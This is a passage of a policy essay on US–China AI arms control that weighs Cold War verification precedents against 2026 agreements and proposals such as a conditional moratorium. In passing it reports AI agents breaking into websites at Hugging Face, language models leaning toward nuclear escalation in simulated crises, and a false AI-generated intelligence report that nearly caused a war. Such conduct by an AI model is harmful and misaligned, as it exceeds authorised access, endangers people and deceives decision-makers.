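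Control over the supply of AI chips could also become a political problem. Hatz reviews work on the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which states would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could easily see a chip registry the same way if the United States and its allies controlled the registry and most of the supply chain. The American and Chinese governments would have to run the registry together.

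Good verification also does not guarantee that a treaty will last. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Inspectors could choose a missile at the other side's base and count its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. The pandemic halted these visits in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no bilateral limit on these weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*).

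The limits on US and Russian nuclear warheads lapsed because of political disagreement, although both countries could still count missiles. Russia proposed keeping the limits for another year and said that Washington never replied, while the Trump administration wanted any new agreement to include China, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. An AI treaty could fail for similar reasons even if all the sensors worked. The United States and China also have far less experience of inspecting each other than the United States and Russia do. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972 and waited 15 years before letting inspectors into each other's missile sites. Governments racing towards AGI may not have 15 years, but they could register chips and test sensors now, before they agree on any limit.

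## Forms of restraint that need little verification

Methods for verifying limits on AI may take years to develop, and the American and Chinese governments could make dangerous decisions before then. Meanwhile, they can look for forms of restraint that don't depend on detecting every violation. Governments tried this several times during the Cold War and just after it, with mixed results.

### Germ weapons

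On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and asked for nothing in return. The country destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted part of Fort Detrick, its main germ warfare centre, to cancer research. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or stockpiling such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

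The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. By the 1980s tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed in 1992.

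The Biological Weapons Convention clearly failed to stop the Soviet Union from building germ weapons, but the United States lost little by keeping to it. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and that American nuclear weapons would deter a germ attack. They also saw that cheap weapons of mass destruction would mostly help poorer countries. Renouncing germ weapons therefore made sense whatever Moscow did. The Soviet Union ended up with weapons that might have killed millions of people, but it could not have used them on Americans without risking nuclear retaliation.

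Soviet officials also seem to have doubted that the Americans had stopped. Nixon opened the converted laboratories to foreign scientists, including Soviet ones, but a state that opens some laboratories can still hide others. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later wrote that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If he is right, the United States was undermining its own best evidence that it had stopped.

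### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries had signed in July 1991 took nine years to negotiate.

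The United States and the Soviet Union together took many thousands of nuclear weapons out of service without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had already dissolved, so American commanders had little use for nuclear shells in Germany. Both governments also feared that Soviet weapons would go missing as the Soviet Union broke up. Each kept a large long-range arsenal, so neither would have been in much danger if the other had hidden some shells.

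Because these commitments were informal, the two sides had no agreed procedure for settling the matter when American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Russia still has somewhere between one and two thousand short-range warheads, several times as many as the United States.

### Hotlines and rules for avoiding accidents

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union used such measures. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it to avoid miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Barack Obama used a descendant of the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir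 Putin about hacking aimed at the American election.

These arrangements leave little to cheat on because nobody gives up a weapon, but they are also easy to abandon. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing the military information that a European agreement called for. China suspended its hotline with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline, but they used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A government that cuts contact to show its anger will tend to do so in a crisis, when a hotline matters most.

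### Restraint a state can afford

All these governments could bear the cost of being cheated. Suppose a state gains 1 if both sides restrain themselves, loses *L* if its rival cheats, and gets 0 if it carries on as before. Restraint is then the better choice when the state thinks the chance that its rival is honest is above

*L* / (1 + *L*)

If the loss from being cheated, *L*, is 0.1, a 9 percent chance that the other side is honest is enough. If *L* is 1, the state needs to put that chance above 50 percent, and if *L* is 9, above 90 percent. For Nixon, *L* was close to zero because he wanted to give up germ weapons anyway. Aschenbrenner expects the winner of an AI race to dominate everyone else, so he would put *L* for a pause in AI far above 9.

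The precedents are less encouraging than they look, because governments gave up things they did not value much. Nobody has shown that a state will give up a weapon it considers decisive while relying only on a rival's promise. But states can choose forms of restraint in AI for which *L* is small, and most of what the United States and China have agreed so far is of that kind.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

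In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, an American research institute, called it the first nuclear agreement of its kind between the two countries. A government would gain almost nothing by breaking it, since hardly any leader wants a machine to make that decision.

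The statement still allows either country to use AI to interpret radar warnings or suggest responses to a president, so a person could approve a launch because of a false report without breaking the agreement. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises, and mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026.

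The United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials quoted in that article argued that such talks give Washington useful insight into Beijing's progress and weaknesses. The first talks took place in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks.

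After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts, which are almost identical, but the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. This discrepancy is harmless, but the governments might also disagree about what counts as an incident.

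Neither the United States nor China has said publicly which AI incidents would trigger an alert to the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on accidents that do serious harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. As of mid-November, the public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

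A government could cheat on an agreement to share warnings about AI accidents by not reporting its own while still receiving its rival's warnings. It would avoid embarrassment and learn a little about the rival's systems, but it would not gain a lead. The rival would be no worse off than before, provided it did not take the lack of reports to mean that the other government's systems were safe.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should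 involve humans, Bessent says*.

This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but it rests on Bessent's account. According to VOA, no written statement issued after the talks includes it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that both countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems. The same article raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, a general could launch a thousand autonomous drones without breaking the agreement. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions.

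A state could gain by cheating on this kind of agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries, and American commanders want much the same. Liao expects that without defined limits, officers under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. This could happen without anyone deciding to break the agreement.

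The two governments confirmed that their next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. There seems to be no public report of the dialogue or its results. In early December their armed forces were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which disagreements within the American administration had slowed, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

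None of these agreements limits the development of AI. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

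The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a quarrel about tariffs or rare earths could also stop it. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks would go further than anything Washington and Beijing have accepted. But the outline includes no limit on development either, and Trump has said that the United States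 opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### What a cheat would gain from going further

The same question can be asked about more ambitious proposals.

States can share AI safety research with little verification, because a country that took without giving would mainly gain better control of its own systems, which would also benefit its rival. The United States applied the same reasoning to nuclear locks, which stop a weapon from working without a code. In 1962 a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

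But safety research can also make AI more useful. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it helped turn language models into popular products. Better safety methods could also weaken a reason for restraint. In the RAND model, with the numbers used earlier, a country is tempted to race alone when the extra harm from haste, *c*, is below 1.6. If shared research cut *c* from 3 to 1, two countries holding back would start to race, and each would end up with a payoff of 5 instead of 6. Two countries already racing would each go from 3 to 5. Since the United States and China are not holding back now, sharing looks likely to help, but mainly for methods that also make careful development safer.

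**Agreed testing before release.** The two governments could agree to make companies test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A country that skipped the tests would get products to customers a few weeks earlier, which would bring in money but not give it a decisive advantage, and its own citizens would bear much of the extra risk. Testing matters especially for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them.

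An agreement like this would be easy to keep because it would leave out the most important models, the ones companies use internally. Systems that Anthropic had not released sped up its research, for example. If the rule covered such models, a cheater could gain months of faster research, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Tests can also be sensitive, since a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information about making one. Governments might therefore share methods and results but keep some questions secret.

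**Costly unilateral signals.** A government can signal peaceful intent by taking a step that only a peaceful state would be willing to take, as Kydd described. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability, but a hostile state could say the same. Letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China was a more substantial concession, but the sales also earned Nvidia money, so Beijing could reasonably see them as business. Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips.

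A government could send a better signal by giving up something valuable where its rival can see it. For example, it could delay a very large data centre that satellites can watch. The rival would have no agreement to break, but it could keep building and gain a few months. Bush's 1991 announcement suggests starting with something that would be worth doing even if the rival ignored it. Nixon's experience suggests that closing one site proves little when another could be hidden. A signal about AI would therefore work better if it involved chips or electricity, which are harder to replace in secret than a laboratory.

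**An AI cartel.** In the collection edited by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and firms could form an "AI cartel" that separates military uses from civilian ones. Members of a cartel usually cooperate because they profit from membership. If the others expelled a member, it could lose access to chips, cloud computing and customers, so the threat of punishment would be more believable than in most treaties.

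Cartels still suffer from cheating. Members of OPEC, the oil producers' group, have often pumped more than their quotas. An AI company that secretly sold a military version of its model would gain revenue, and other members might find out from its customers. A government that secretly used a civilian model to plan attacks would gain more and be much harder to catch. Chinese companies would have to publish fewer of their models, since a cartel cannot control what anyone can download. Firms would have a reason to like a cartel, because it would keep out new competitors. That makes it easier to form, but it would also support Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture. Competition law normally forbids such deals between rival companies, so governments would have to authorise the cartel.

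Under a **conditional moratorium**, one government would announce that it will stop training more powerful models if the other does too. This is the only one of the five options that would directly stop the race, but it is also the one where a cheat could gain most. A short pause makes the loss easier to bear for the country that complies. Suppose each pause lasts three months and each country needs a month to restart. If one country cheats from the first day and the other finds out when the pause is due for renewal, the cheat gains about four months. In a one-year pause with no earlier check, it would gain 13.

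A four-month gap is close to the one some analysts already see between American and Chinese models, and China has tolerated that gap. But automated research could make a four-month lead worth far more than it is today. Keeping the pause short also helps only if something, such as a whistleblower or an unexplained demand for electricity, reveals the cheating before the governments renew the pause.

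Neither government has shown much interest. Trump rejects a slowdown. Leading Chinese experts also rejected one at a forum in Hong Kong, after Amodei and Altman called for more caution on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told the forum that development mattered most, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred civil aviation's model of safety standards and compulsory incident reports.

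These experts left some room for agreement. Gao wanted restrictions to target systems that could go beyond their design limits or change their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that AI had already begun to help improve itself. A ban on letting AI develop its successors without human direction would address both concerns and be much narrower than a moratorium on all training. A country that broke the ban might speed up its research, but it would also risk the loss of control that the ban was meant to prevent. Triolo thinks the new channel won't work without compulsory incident reports of the kind Gong proposed.

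### Whether agreements bind only the honest

Sceptics argue that an agreement without strong verification restrains only the states that intend to keep it. Their best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, because the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. They add that an AI agreement would impose an unequal burden, because China is less transparent than the United States and a Chinese breach might stay secret for years, as the Soviet one did. Bessent takes a similar view, calling an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

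Sceptics are right that the Soviet Union built biological weapons in violation of the convention, but it might well have built them without one. An honest state loses from an unverified agreement only if it gives up something it would otherwise have kept and later needs. The United States gave up weapons it did not want. It would also give up little by sharing safety research or opening an incident channel, so the sceptics' objection hardly applies to those measures. The objection is strong against a long moratorium on systems that a government believes to be decisive.

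An agreement also makes cheating harder. A state that breaks one has to work in secret, without foreign partners and with fewer people who know. If the breach comes to light, it is more alarming than the same activity would have been without an agreement. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about confidence-building measures, which are unlikely to deter an aggressor but can give early warning when a state departs from expected behaviour. Early warning worked poorly with Soviet germ weapons. The leak at Sverdlovsk raised suspicions in 1979, but it took a defector ten years later to show the scale of the programme.

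A state can practise restraint honestly and still hedge. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, it kept a smaller programme of defensive research. This was sensible, but a suspicious Soviet official could have taken it for the weapons programme under another name. A government that paused its most advanced AI training could likewise use its chips for permitted work and keep its researchers ready to resume, which might look to a rival much like preparing to cheat.
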